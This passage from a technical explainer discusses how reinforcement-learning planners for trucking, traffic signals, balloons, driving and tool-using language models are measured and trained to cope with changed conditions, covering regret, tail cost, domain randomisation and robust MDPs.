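The performance gap is the planner's result under the new conditions minus its result under the reference conditions. Regret is the difference between the planner's result and that of the best policy for the new conditions. The optimality gap is the planner's extra cost over the best known solution, as a percentage of that solution's cost. Tail cost, or conditional value at risk, is in the last column and is the average cost of the most expensive trips. Slow does best on the performance gap, Quick on regret and the optimality gap, and Careful on tail cost.

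Slow looks stable because it was always poor. It might send every truck along a valley road that snow hardly affects and that nobody in a hurry would choose. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* contains a real case, from simulations of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt with and without accidents that block lanes. Max-pressure is a simple rule that favours the traffic movements with the biggest difference between the queues before and after the junction. In IDQN, each signal learns separately with DQN, and in FMA2C regional managers guide the individual signals. The times are average seconds per trip:

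| Controller | No incidents | Incidents | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 551 | 551 | −0.1% |
| Fixed-time | 295 | 309 | +4.7% |
| Random phases | 327 | 349 | +7.0% |
| IDQN | 243 | 263 | +8.3% |
| FMA2C | 253 | 282 | +11.6% |

Choosing phases at random is more robust than IDQN if judged by the gap alone, although trips take a third longer than with IDQN. The learned controllers were trained separately for each column, so their gaps do not measure zero-shot performance. The study rates FMA2C the most robust learned controller overall, mainly because it learns steadily. But on a simulated grid of 16 junctions, trips were faster under IDQN with incidents (192 seconds) than under FMA2C without them (216 seconds).

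The performance gap also includes both the planner's mistakes and the difficulty of the new conditions. An accident lengthens trips under any controller, and in the first row of the fuel table the planner paid $240 more even though it made the best choice. The traffic study therefore also reports each controller's improvement over max-pressure, but a weak baseline can inflate that improvement. With incidents in Ingolstadt, IDQN's trips were 52% shorter than max-pressure's but only 15% shorter than the fixed timetable's.

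Regret removes the difficulty that every planner shares, but its size depends on what the planner is compared with. In the earlier refuelling example, the best policy cost $60,000 and perfect hindsight would have cut that to $55,000 on average, so the policy has zero regret against other policies and $5,000 against hindsight. Regret can also be low when results are very bad. If snow triples the cost of every route, a planner that takes the best route has no regret but may still miss all its deliveries.

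The optimality gap makes trips of different lengths comparable. An extra half hour is 25% of a two-hour trip and 2.5% of a 20-hour trip. An average of percentages therefore gives short trips the same weight as long ones, even if the long trips account for most of the fuel bill. An average over all trips can also hide the cases that matter, which is why Yang and Fan reported their filtered groups separately.

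The best known solution is not always optimal, either. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures neural routing solvers against LKH3, a conventional search program. On delivery problems of the kind it trained on, a solver called POMO has a gap of −0.93%, so its routes are shorter than the supposed optimum, because LKH3 stopped searching too early. If LKH3's routes were 1.5% longer than the true best, POMO's would still be about 0.6% too long.

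Tail cost measures the worst trips, which an average can hide. Quick has the lowest average in snow, but its worst trips take 22 hours, perhaps because it takes a risky route over a mountain pass. Tail cost is also noisy, because the worst 5% of 100 trips is only five trips, and one unusual accident can dominate them. It also leaves out any kind of disaster that didn't happen during the test.

Some researchers report results for the worst group of conditions instead of the worst trips. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) compares a new learned controller with an old one over nine patterns of traffic demand, and finds that the new one raises the lowest average speed by about 38%. The slowest pattern differed between the controllers, so the 38% is not the improvement on any single pattern. On average, the new controller did better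 on each of the nine patterns, although some of its individual runs were no better than the old controller's, or slightly worse.

### The shift adaptation score

A planner that keeps learning after a change can fall sharply and then recover, so one result before and one after can miss most of what happened. Wibowo and colleagues combine several stages of the response into a shift adaptation score (SAS). They first put performance Z on a scale from 0 to 1. In their grid experiment it is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its target. The right-hand column gives averages over five runs for DQN, after the change that displaced the agent's view by one cell:

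| Quantity | Meaning | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Z_pre | Average in the 50 episodes before the change | 0.958 |
| Z_post | Average in the 150 episodes after it | 0.440 |
| Z_min | Lowest point after the change | 0.168 |
| Z_end | Performance at the end of the 150 episodes | 0.612 |
| T_rec | Episodes from the change until recovery to 0.90, or 150 if that never happens | 127.6 |

T_rec is zero if the agent never falls below its earlier average or never falls below the 0.90 target. The next step adjusts the average after the change towards the average before it:

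Z_final = Z_post + (Z_pre − Z_post) × (1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)

The score is then

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H) × (1 − (Z_end − Z_min)) × (1 − Z_end)],

where H is the 150 episodes of the window. The top combines performance over the whole window with performance at its end. The bottom is a penalty for slow recovery. It shrinks when the agent climbs a long way from its lowest point and disappears when the agent ends with a perfect success rate.

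For DQN, the average Z_final over the five runs is 0.644. The formula is not linear, so applying it to the table's averages gives 0.626 instead. The numerator is √(0.644 × 0.612) ≈ 0.628, and the denominator is 1 + (127.6/150) × (1 − 0.444) × (1 − 0.612) ≈ 1.184. Dividing gives a score of 0.53. When the obstacles started to move, DQN scored 0.837 and ended at 0.912.

Very different responses can have almost the same score. PPO scored 0.733 after the change of view, though its performance fell to 0.54 before finishing at 0.90. A2C scored 0.736 after the change that rounded its action scores, and its performance never fell below 0.76 on average and finished at 0.78. An operator who plans to run the system for years would prefer PPO's response, while A2C's would suit one who cannot tolerate a bad week.

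The score can also be higher for a planner that was always poor than for a better one. Suppose one planner succeeds half the time both before and after a change. Its success rate never drops, so T_rec is zero and its score is 0.50. Another planner succeeds 90% of the time before the change and 55% after it. This planner is better both before and after the change, but the penalty for never getting back to 90% lowers its score to about 0.42.

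The recovery threshold and the averaging window, both chosen before the experiment, also affect the results. PPO's success rate averaged about 0.73 before the change, so "recovery" to 0.90 required it to perform much better than its earlier average. The success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new failure can lower it by at most 0.02. DQN's immediate drop of 0.016 after the change of view was therefore close to the largest immediate drop the measure could show.

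Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting the score with its parts, and they keep the immediate drop separate. They also warn against mistaking small variation between tests for robustness. VRL3, a method for controlling a robot hand from camera images, succeeded about 90% of the time in training, but 0% of the time when the colours changed slightly and still 0% when they changed a lot. They call this "persistent poor performance rather than robustness".

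### Why tests need many conditions

These scores describe only the conditions tested. If a planner fails in 10% of the conditions it will meet, a test on five randomly chosen conditions has a 59% chance of finding no failure. With 30 conditions, the chance is about 4%. Hand-picked conditions can be worse than a small random sample, because researchers may choose easy ones without noticing.

Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how far this can distort a ranking. They took six traffic signal controllers from a public benchmark. Four were learned, one was a tuned fixed timetable and one was max-pressure. The published comparison they examined rested on a single junction in Ingolstadt. They tested the controllers on 164 junctions modelled on Salt Lake City, giving more weight to the more common types:

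overall score = Σ pᵢsᵢ,

where pᵢ is the weight of junction i and sᵢ is the average delay there, divided by the delay under an untuned fixed timetable. A score of 1 is no better than that timetable, and lower is better.

IPPO, in which each signal learns separately with PPO, scored 0.84 at the Ingolstadt junction, a 16% cut in delay. But across Salt Lake City it scored 1.7, a 70% increase in delay and the worst result of the six controllers. The tuned timetable and max-pressure both beat all four learned controllers.

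The result shows that a training method that works at one junction can fail at others, even when it trains a new policy at each one. It does not show what happens when one trained policy is moved to a new junction. Jayawardana and colleagues say that their results are not evidence against learned traffic signals in general, and the controllers are now several years old. The same problem occurs outside traffic control. Four learning algorithms all had perfect scores on the standard version of a pole-balancing task, but the best of them fully solved 61% of 576 versions with different poles, carts, forces and gravity.

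Training every method at every junction takes a lot of computation, so they also tried estimating the overall score from a subset of junctions. The best approach grouped similar junctions, tested one from each group and weighted its score by the group's total share. The estimate became reasonably accurate when the subset reached about half the family, which still means some 80 training runs per method. They also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores to show where a method fails.

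Later evaluations are much larger. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) models 16,334 junctions in ten US cities, with about a million scenarios that vary traffic, temperature, humidity and other factors. The task is to reduce the total emissions of all the cars by controlling the speed of some of them near a signal. This time one policy had to serve a whole city. Four learning algorithms were trained on Salt Lake City or Atlanta, and all of them failed at many junctions in the city they had trained on. The policies that two of the algorithms learned in Salt Lake City were then tested in Atlanta without further training, and both did poorly.

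The scoring rule in *IntersectionZoo* leaves out some of the damage a policy can do. If a policy lets fewer cars through a junction than human drivers would, its emission benefit there counts as zero. A policy that causes a jam can therefore get the same score as one that changes nothing.

Results can still reverse from one city to the next. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) turns learned controllers into short programs and compares each program with its original controller under traffic flows that differ from those in training. In six of seven road networks, the program gave shorter travel times in all 20 runs. In Atlanta, it did so in only two of 20, and its travel times were about 21% longer. The average improvement across all seven networks is about 25%, which would mislead anyone choosing a controller for Atlanta.

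The variety of shifted test sets matters as well as their number. Yi and colleagues count between four and seven in earlier benchmarks of neural routing solvers, and build 179. A benchmark limited to two of the customary customer layouts would have missed three of POMO's failures on delivery problems. POMO's gap is about −0.2% on those layouts, but 7% when the customers lie in a ring and 8% when they lie in stripes or when the vehicles' capacity changes.

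Most of those tests change where customers are or what they order. *SVRPBench* (2025) instead adds congestion and random delays to more than 500 delivery problems. Two neural solvers, POMO and AM, performed over 20% worse under shifted conditions, while conventional methods remained competitive.

When traffic and customers both differ between two tests, a higher cost could come from either. *KAYROS* (2026) pairs each static delivery problem with versions that have time-dependent traffic, so researchers can change the congestion or the delivery windows while keeping the customers where they are. Because the traffic in these pairs is synthetic, a second set of problems uses measured road speeds, which are more realistic but make it harder to vary one factor at a time.

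## Training on randomised conditions

The usual way to prepare a planner for varied conditions is to vary them in training. In domain randomisation, each training episode draws new conditions from a chosen range, and the training algorithm searches for the policy with the best average return across that range.

### How domain randomisation works

Robotics researchers use the method to train policies in a simulator that will still work on a real machine. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes the standard version, which would go like this for a truck planner:

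1. Choose the factors to vary, such as the fuel price, the delay on each road and the queue at each charger.
2. Choose the lowest and highest value of each factor, and how likely the values in between are. The standard version makes them equally likely.
3. Decide which factors should rise and fall together. The standard version draws each one separately.
4. At the start of an episode, draw a value for every factor, set up the simulator with these values and run the trip.
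5. Update the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, then go back to step 4.

Training maximises an average of averages:

J(π) = E_{c ~ ρ} [ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, c ] ]

Here c stands for the conditions of one episode and ρ for the distribution they are drawn from. The inner average is over chance events during a trip under fixed conditions, and the outer average is over the conditions. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simulator as a family of MDPs, one for each possible draw. The engineer who chooses ρ therefore decides what the policy will be robust to. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the policy should work in a new setting if the training range includes that setting's true values.

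The standard version can change any part of the MDP except the reward rule and the discount factor. It can vary the fuel price if the price is part of the state, because the reward rule then stays the same when the price changes.

### Policies that see the conditions, infer them or cannot tell

Training on the same randomly drawn conditions can produce very different policies, depending on what the policy observes. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) explains that if the policy sees the conditions, adding them to the state turns the family of MDPs into one ordinary MDP. Otherwise, the policy has to estimate the conditions from what has happened so far. For example, if a truck takes 50 minutes on a 30-minute road, the delay is evidence about that day's traffic. Using such evidence requires memory, and *DR2L* (2021) describes earlier work that used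 a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. A policy that has no memory and cannot see the conditions must act the same way in all conditions that look alike.

In the two-route example, at a fuel price of p dollars per litre, route A costs 400 + 300p dollars and route B costs 480 + 240p. If training draws prices from $0.80 to $1.20, A is cheaper in every episode, by $32 at the lowest price and $8 at the highest. Always picking A earns the best possible return, so training doesn't reward the policy for using the price, even if the price is among its observations. At $1.80, the policy will probably still pick A, which then costs $28 more than B.

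When fuel prices are drawn uniformly from $0.80 to $2.00, the range includes the switching price of $1.33. A policy that sees the price can now earn more by picking A below $1.33 and B above it. A policy that cannot see the price always picks B, because at the average price of $1.40, B costs $816 and A costs $820. Its regret falls steadily from $32 at a price of $0.80 to zero at $1.33. This regret averages $16 over that 44% of the range, or about $7 a trip overall.

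| Training range | Sees the price? | What it learns | Average regret from $0.80 to $2.00 | Regret at $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 to $1.20 | Yes or no | Always A | $11.11 | $0 |
| $0.80 to $2.00 | No | Always B | $7.11 | $20 |
| $0.80 to $2.00 | Yes | A below $1.33, B above | $0 | $0 |

More training cannot remove the $7 regret, because the price is unknown when the policy chooses, but memory can remove most of it. Suppose each episode is ten trips at one price, and the policy receives its fuel bill after each trip. It picks B on the first trip, infers the price from the bill and chooses correctly on the other nine, which reduces the average regret to about 71 cents a trip.

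The average also gives rare conditions little weight. If 99% of training episodes have prices below $1.20 and 1% have a price of $2.00, learning to switch saves $40 in one episode out of 100, or an average of 40 cents per episode. *Physical AI* (2026) also points out that including the real value in the range achieves little when training almost never draws anything close to it.

### Storms and traffic jams that come together

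Drawing each factor separately gets the frequency of storms and traffic jams right, but not how often they occur together. Suppose 5% of days have a storm and 10% have a jam. Separate draws put both on 0.5% of days. If 80% of storms cause a jam, the true figure is 4%, eight times as high.

This can change the best route. Suppose a valley road always takes 5 hours. A mountain pass takes 4 hours on a normal day and 5 in a storm or a jam, but 30 if both happen at once, because trucks get stuck overnight. A planner that has to choose before knowing the conditions would see these averages for the pass:

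| How training draws the conditions | Storm only | Jam only | Both | Average time over the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 4.27 hours |
| Together, as they really occur | 1% | 6% | 4% | 5.11 hours |

The planner takes the pass when each condition is drawn separately in training, but takes the valley when it is trained on the combinations that actually occur. Drawing conditions separately can also waste training on days that never happen, such as those with heavy snow in a heatwave.

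*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) assumed for simplicity that the factors were uncorrelated and left correlations to future work. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends including dependencies between them. For weather and traffic, a simple way to do this is to draw whole recorded days, as Vaidheeswaran and colleagues did with the August winds. Each draw keeps the combination of conditions from a real day, but this method cannot produce combinations missing from the archive.

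### How wide the range should be

Training on a wide range of conditions can worsen a policy in two ways. First, a policy that cannot tell the conditions apart has to compromise between them. In the price example, the wide range made the policy that could not see the price $20 a trip worse at the ordinary price of $1.00. Second, even if the policy can tell the conditions apart and does not have to compromise, one network still has more to learn from the same amount of training.

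*GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a small drone. One trained on a fixed simulated drone, and the other on drones whose mass, inertia and motor response varied separately by up to 10%. Across 1,000 test episodes with the same 10% variation, the fixed policy averaged a reward of 440 and the randomised one 643. This result doesn't show whether randomisation helps with drones outside that range.

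*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three randomisation ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with the middle range, 0.27 with the wide one and 0.35 with the narrow one. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested four widths on several simulated robots and found no steady improvement as the range grew. Narrow randomisation often beat none, but widening the range further could undo some of the gain. The best width depended on both the task and the learning algorithm.

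*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises engineers to measure what they can and randomise only what remains uncertain. Engineers can also widen the range of randomised conditions during training. *Physical AI* describes a method that widens each range once the policy performs well enough on the current one. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an automatic method for choosing the distribution of conditions did about as well as bounds tuned by hand.

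A training range wide enough for a machine's physical properties can be far too narrow for fuel prices. The laser study's hand-set range allowed an error of up to 25% in one physical property. The same margin around the pre-war US diesel price of about $3.80 a gallon would have ended at $4.75, well short of the $5.94 that truckers paid in mid-November 2026. An operator who wants a planner to handle such a price has to include it in the training range before there is any record of it. The operator should also give the policy the price as an input, so that training on the wider range does not worsen its decisions at ordinary prices.

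### The Loon balloons

The best-known test outside a simulator took place in the stratosphere, on balloons that Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, used to provide internet access. A balloon can control only its height, so it steers by moving to a height where the wind blows the right way. It measures the wind only along its own path and relies on imperfect forecasts for the wind elsewhere.

In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues trained a controller to keep a balloon within 50 km of a fixed point. They added random noise to the wind data so that the controller would not depend on the recorded winds being exactly right. Candido (2020) says in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training used tens of millions of simulated flight hours. A separate safety layer limited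 what the controller could do.

In July 2019, one balloon flew over Peru under an early version of the learned controller, while another flew nearby under StationSeeker, the system that Loon's engineers had refined over years. The balloon under the learned controller stayed closer to the target throughout. A 39-day test followed at a site over the Pacific where StationSeeker was known to do very well. The learned controller flew a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 hours in total, an average of about three in the air at a time. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power.

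According to Candido, StationSeeker headed straight for the target, often overshot and had to turn back. The learned controller approached more slowly and drifted within the permitted area, which saved energy for when the wind carried it out. Loon then adopted the learned controller for normal operations, before the company closed in 2021.

This is strong evidence that a planner trained in simulation can cope with real winds for weeks. It is weaker evidence for randomisation in particular, because the flights compared a learned controller with a hand-designed one, not with the same controller trained without noise. The 39 days also covered only part of a year at one location. Schuler and Kiselev (2025), in *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later studied seasonal differences. They trained balloon controllers on synthetic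 winds built from years of weather-balloon measurements. A balloon cannot steer if the wind is the same at every height, so they scored each forecast by how varied its winds were and compared this score with the controllers' success in different months.

### Driving in unfamiliar cities

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy in a simulator that fills real road maps with generated traffic. For each episode, the simulator randomises starting positions, vehicle sizes, traffic-light timings, parked cars, roadworks, crashes and pedestrians. It also randomises how strongly each vehicle accelerates and steers, and how much the reward counts goals such as comfort and progress. The policy observes these handling and reward values, so it can adapt to them instead of learning one compromise for all of them. It learns entirely by trial and error, without recordings of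 human drivers.

To test transfer, Wu and colleagues trained five policies, each on a different set of maps: the Waymo dataset, the full nuPlan dataset, nuPlan's US cities, Las Vegas alone, and five synthetic towns from CARLA. They tested each policy, with no further training, on Waymo and on nuPlan's four cities. Two scores measured how closely simulated vehicles matched the motion of recorded ones and how safely a single car drove among replayed traffic.

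The source of the training maps made little difference to the policies' scores. Averaged over the five test locations, realism ranged from 0.720, for the policy trained on the five synthetic towns, to 0.731, and safety ranged from 0.722 to 0.740. The test location had a much larger effect, with average safety of 0.544 in Las Vegas and at least 0.82 in the other three cities. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, the policy trained only on US cities scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for the policy whose training included Singapore.

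Wu and colleagues attribute these results to the randomisation, but all five policies used it, so the study has no unrandomised policy to compare them with. The left-hand driving result also has a simpler partial explanation. The policy observes nearby lanes, and the map includes their direction, so the policy has the information it needs to drive on the correct side in Singapore. On Waymo's own maps, the Waymo policy scored 0.745 and the nuPlan policy 0.713, a larger difference than any between the overall averages. Each test used only about 100 scenes, which is too few to interpret small differences.

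A separate policy scored 70.9 out of 100 on InterPlan, a set of scenes with roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and heavy traffic. The best earlier planner scored 63.7. The policy also had the highest score in ordinary nuPlan driving, at 94.2. Doing well on both is unusual. For example, one rule-based planner set up for ordinary driving scored 92.3 there and 42.0 on InterPlan. Wu and colleagues note that the InterPlan scenes resemble those their simulator generates, so the result supports training on foreseeable problems but is weaker evidence about unforeseen ones. The scores also don't measure how the policy would drive on ice, because it received exact positions instead of camera images, and Wu and colleagues list tyre friction among the problems that randomisation does not fully solve.

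### Currents with missing detail

*Optimal navigation in two-dimensional flows* (Parfenyev, 2026) studies a planner trained on too little detail rather than too little variety. The planner must steer a craft across a simulated turbulent flow. The craft's own speed is only 30% of the fastest current's, so it often has to ride the current. The planner trains on a flow without the small eddies, which a coarse ocean forecast would also miss, and is then tested on the full flow.

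With light filtering, the craft took nearly the same routes as one trained on the full flow. As Parfenyev removed larger eddies, the craft reached the target less often, and its successful trips tended to take longer. Large eddies hold most of the energy and so determine the route, while the craft can correct for small eddies that move more slowly than it does. A ship operator could test a forecast in the same way by comparing the speed of the currents it leaves out with the speed of the ship.

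The results varied widely. With the heaviest filtering, in a flow frozen at one moment, one learning algorithm never reached the target and another reached it about half the time. For a second pair of start and end points, their ranking reversed. The coarse and full flows were also versions of the same turbulence, so the tests included no new weather pattern.

The experiment shows that a robust policy can be slower. In turbulence that changes over time, policies trained on the full flow took 35 to 75% longer than the fastest path found by conventional optimisation. However, turning the craft 0.02 degrees at the start of that path was enough to make it miss the target. The learned policies reached the target in more than 99% of trials. Always steering towards the target worked in about 96% of trials for one pair of start and target points and almost never for the other.

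### Tool-using language models

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models that carry out requests by calling software tools. It alters 199 tasks in 22 ways, grouped by the part of a decision process they affect. The model might receive a misspelt request (observation), a list of tools that includes a decoy (action), misleading labels about a tool's cost or speed (reward), or an error message after its first call (transition).

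They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples disturbed in the first three ways, and left out the error messages on purpose. The comparison model had the same starting point and training method, but undisturbed examples. The table gives the drop in accuracy from undisturbed tasks, in percentage points:

| Disturbance | In the randomised training? | Drop after ordinary training | Drop after randomised training |
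|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Yes | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Action | Yes | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Reward | Yes | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Transition | No | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Randomised training closed about a quarter of the gap for misleading labels but did not narrow it for decoy tools, although training included both. It also closed about a quarter of the gap for error messages, which training never included. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues attribute this last improvement to the model giving up less often. In 1,194 tests with an error message, the number where the model gave up fell from 380 to about 240. Calls that were still wrong rose from 428 to about 462, because some of the extra attempts also failed.

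Another of their tests compares training on a disturbance with training only on other disturbances. The ordinary model got 18.8% of the tasks with misleading labels right. Training on misspelt requests and decoy tools raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that also included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising with misleading labels. On undisturbed tasks, the randomised model scored 64.3% and the ordinary one 63.8%. This shows no loss from the randomised training, but the margin of error was 6.5 points, so there could have been a small one.

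### Choosing which conditions to train on

In *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2024) train several policies, each under a single set of conditions, rather than one policy for all conditions. They then use whichever policy works best in each new case. Training takes much more compute than testing, so they try to predict which training conditions would make the next policy most useful.

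The prediction assumes that a policy gets steadily worse as conditions move away from those it trained on. If x is the training condition and x′ the new one, then

predicted score at x′ = score at x − θ|x − x′|,

where θ is the loss per unit of distance. The score at x is itself unknown until someone trains a policy there, so a statistical model estimates it from the policies trained so far, with a bonus for conditions where the estimate is uncertain. For each candidate x, the method adds up the predicted improvements over the best existing policy in every condition. It then trains at the x with the largest total.

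Suppose traffic at a junction ranges from 500 to 1,500 vehicles an hour, and every policy scores 100 at the traffic level it trained on and loses 1 point for every 10 vehicles an hour above or below that. A single policy does best if it trains at 1,000, where it averages 75 over the whole range. Adding a second policy trained at about 667 or 1,333 raises the average to 83, if the better policy is used at each traffic level. Adding a third at the other of those two levels raises it to 92.

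Cho and colleagues ran ten traffic tests, each of which varied one factor over 40 or 50 values. They covered traffic signals, fuel-saving driving near signals (eco-driving) and advice to human drivers on speed or acceleration. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| What varied | A separate policy for every value | One policy for all values | 15 policies at random values | 15 policies at chosen values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
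| Speed limit at a signal | 0.886 | 0.608 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| Share of cars under control, eco-driving | 0.526 | 0.195 | 0.621 | 0.652 |
| Length of green light, eco-driving | 0.385 | 0.423 | 0.472 | 0.493 |
| Duration of each acceleration instruction, highway ramp | 0.428 | 0.537 | 0.660 | 0.628 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.678 | 0.606 | 0.759 | 0.767 |

The single policy received the current value as an input, which makes it the closest of the four to domain randomisation with visible conditions. It had the lowest average, so this information was not enough when one network had to learn all the conditions. More surprisingly, 15 policies did better than a separate policy for every value. Training sometimes goes badly, and a policy trained on slightly different traffic can then do better than the one trained for that exact traffic.

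About nine tenths of the improvement over separate training came from having 15 policies to pick from, since random values did almost as well as chosen ones. The chosen values saved computation, and matched the better of the first two approaches with up to 30 times less training data. To get these scores, someone must try every policy in every condition and keep the best one for each. On the road, an operator would have to recognise the current condition and know which policy suits it.

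Loss does not always grow in proportion to distance. In the two-route example, a policy trained at a fuel price of $1.30 picks route A. It loses nothing if the price falls to $1.00, but loses $16 if the price rises by the same amount, to $1.60. Cho and colleagues' method also handles only one varying factor at a time.

*Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Cho and Wu, 2026) addresses both problems. Its method works with several factors. After training each new policy, it checks whether scores fall on both sides of the training condition and whether all the policies do about equally well on their own training conditions. If both hold, it chooses training conditions so that every condition is close to one of them. Otherwise, it goes back to the earlier approach. Across tests that included eco-driving, simulated robots and crop management, it beat the best earlier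 method by 12.5% on a combined score.

*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy on all conditions, then makes several specialist copies and trains each further on a small region of those conditions, with more training for the copies predicted to gain most. One test used delivery problems with 1,000 combinations of customer layout and vehicle capacity. The broadly trained policy's routes came within 1.25% of a strong conventional solver's in 6.8% of the combinations. Further training on all conditions raised the figure to 11.0%, while four specialists reached 26.4%. When customers had delivery windows and the target was 3%, the broad policy already succeeded in 40.9% of combinations, and specialists did barely better than further broad training, at 46.9% against 46.0%.

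## Cautious policies and adaptive policies

A set of specialist policies is useful only if the operator can tell which conditions hold. If nobody can tell, the alternative is a robust policy, which performs acceptably across a set of possible conditions. An adaptive policy instead observes or infers the current conditions and adjusts its actions to them.

In the two-route example, suppose the fuel price could be anything from $0.80 to $2.00 a litre, and nobody knows how likely each price is:

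| Policy | Cost at $0.80 | Cost at $2.00 | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | $640 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $40 |
| Always B | $672 | $960 | $960 | $32 |
| Sees the price, picks the cheaper route | $640 | $960 | $960 | $0 |

Route B is the cautious choice by both measures for a planner that has no access to the fuel price. Access to the price does not lower the highest cost, because the best route still costs $960 when fuel is at $2.00. When fuel is cheap, it saves up to $32 a trip compared with always taking B.

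The two measures can rank A and B differently. If the price could not rise above $1.60, B would still have the lower highest cost ($864 against $880), but A would have the lower highest regret ($16 against $32). Highest cost is the better measure for a haulier that one very expensive month could bankrupt. Highest regret suits a haulier that can pay the bill in any case and wants to avoid waste.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

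An ordinary MDP has one transition model P. A robust MDP has a set 𝒫 of possible models, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return under the worst of them:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, P]

In a robust MDP, the planner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the model from a set that hurts it most. The set can also contain different reward rules, such as one for each fuel price in the table. The worst condition in the set therefore determines the policy, however rare that condition is. Domain randomisation averages over conditions instead, so a condition that it rarely draws has little influence.

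For example, the truck heading for the port takes 7 + 6q hours on average through Marsh, where q is the probability that snow has closed the road beyond the town, and 9 hours by the direct road from Upton. Suppose the operator knows only that q is between 10% and 40%. In the worst case, q is 40% and the route through Marsh averages 9.4 hours, so the robust policy is to take the direct road.

*Robust Adaptive Routing Under Uncertainty* (2014) distinguishes risk, which is uncertainty about the outcome, from ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities. A driver who knows that the probability q is 20% faces only risk, while one who knows only that it is between 10% and 40% also faces ambiguity. The paper uses distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst probability distribution in a set, to plan routes that the driver can revise on the way.

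The usual solution method works backwards from the destination, as for an ordinary MDP, but with a minimum inside the maximum:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′)]

V(s) is the best return the planner can guarantee from state s. The formula lets the opponent choose a different worst model for every state and action, which can make the policy too cautious. Suppose a ship sails west and then back east, and each leg takes 8 hours with the wind behind it and 13 against it. If the wind blows from the east or from the west for the whole trip, the trip takes 21 hours. The formula allows a headwind on both legs, which would take 26 hours. Ruling out such impossible combinations generally makes the problem much harder to solve.

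### How large the set should be

A larger set protects against more conditions, but the protection can cost something on ordinary days. In the Marsh example, the policy depends only on the highest closure probability in the set:

| Highest closure probability in the set | Route | Average time if q is really 20% | Average time if q is really 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one third | Through Marsh | 8.2 hours | 9.4 hours |
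| Above one third | Direct | 9 hours | 9 hours |

Caution adds 48 minutes to the average trip in an ordinary winter and saves 24 minutes in a bad one. If every winter is one of these two kinds, caution lowers the long-run average only when more than two thirds of winters are bad. An operator might still accept the extra time to avoid the 13-hour trips that result when the truck reaches a closed road.

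A common choice of set is every distribution within some distance of the recorded one. The type of distance matters as much as the radius. In the earlier example of a road that had always taken 30 or 40 minutes, a harsh winter brought some 90-minute trips. A set based on KL divergence from the records allows only travel times that have already occurred, so it excludes 90-minute trips at any finite radius. A set based on Wasserstein distance includes the harsh winter once its radius reaches 12 minutes. At that radius it also includes a winter in which every trip takes 12 minutes longer, so the policy must allow for that too.

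### Routes with less variable travel times

Distributional reinforcement learning has a similar name but solves a different problem. It learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, whereas ordinary methods learn only the average. This distribution describes how much trips vary under the training conditions, but it does not account for the possibility that real conditions differ from them.

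Lin, Szenher and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Route Planning with Distributional Reinforcement Learning in a Stochastic Road Network*, use this to find steadier routes. If Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, it has the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state:

Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

Their network represents Z for each action as a list of equally likely values. The mean of the list is the usual expected return, and its spread measures how unpredictable the trip is. At each junction, the planner compares the two actions with the highest means. If the means differ by more than a chosen threshold, it takes the one with the higher mean. Otherwise, it takes the one with the smaller variance.

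The planner was tested on road maps from two of CARLA's towns. Each step took 1 unit of time, except at a pedestrian crossing on the shortest route, where the time varied randomly between 0 and 2 and averaged 1. The crossing did not change the average travel time, so minimising the average gave no reason to avoid it. The distributional planner could go round the crossing when set to favour consistent travel times, while the standard learning methods did not account for the variation.

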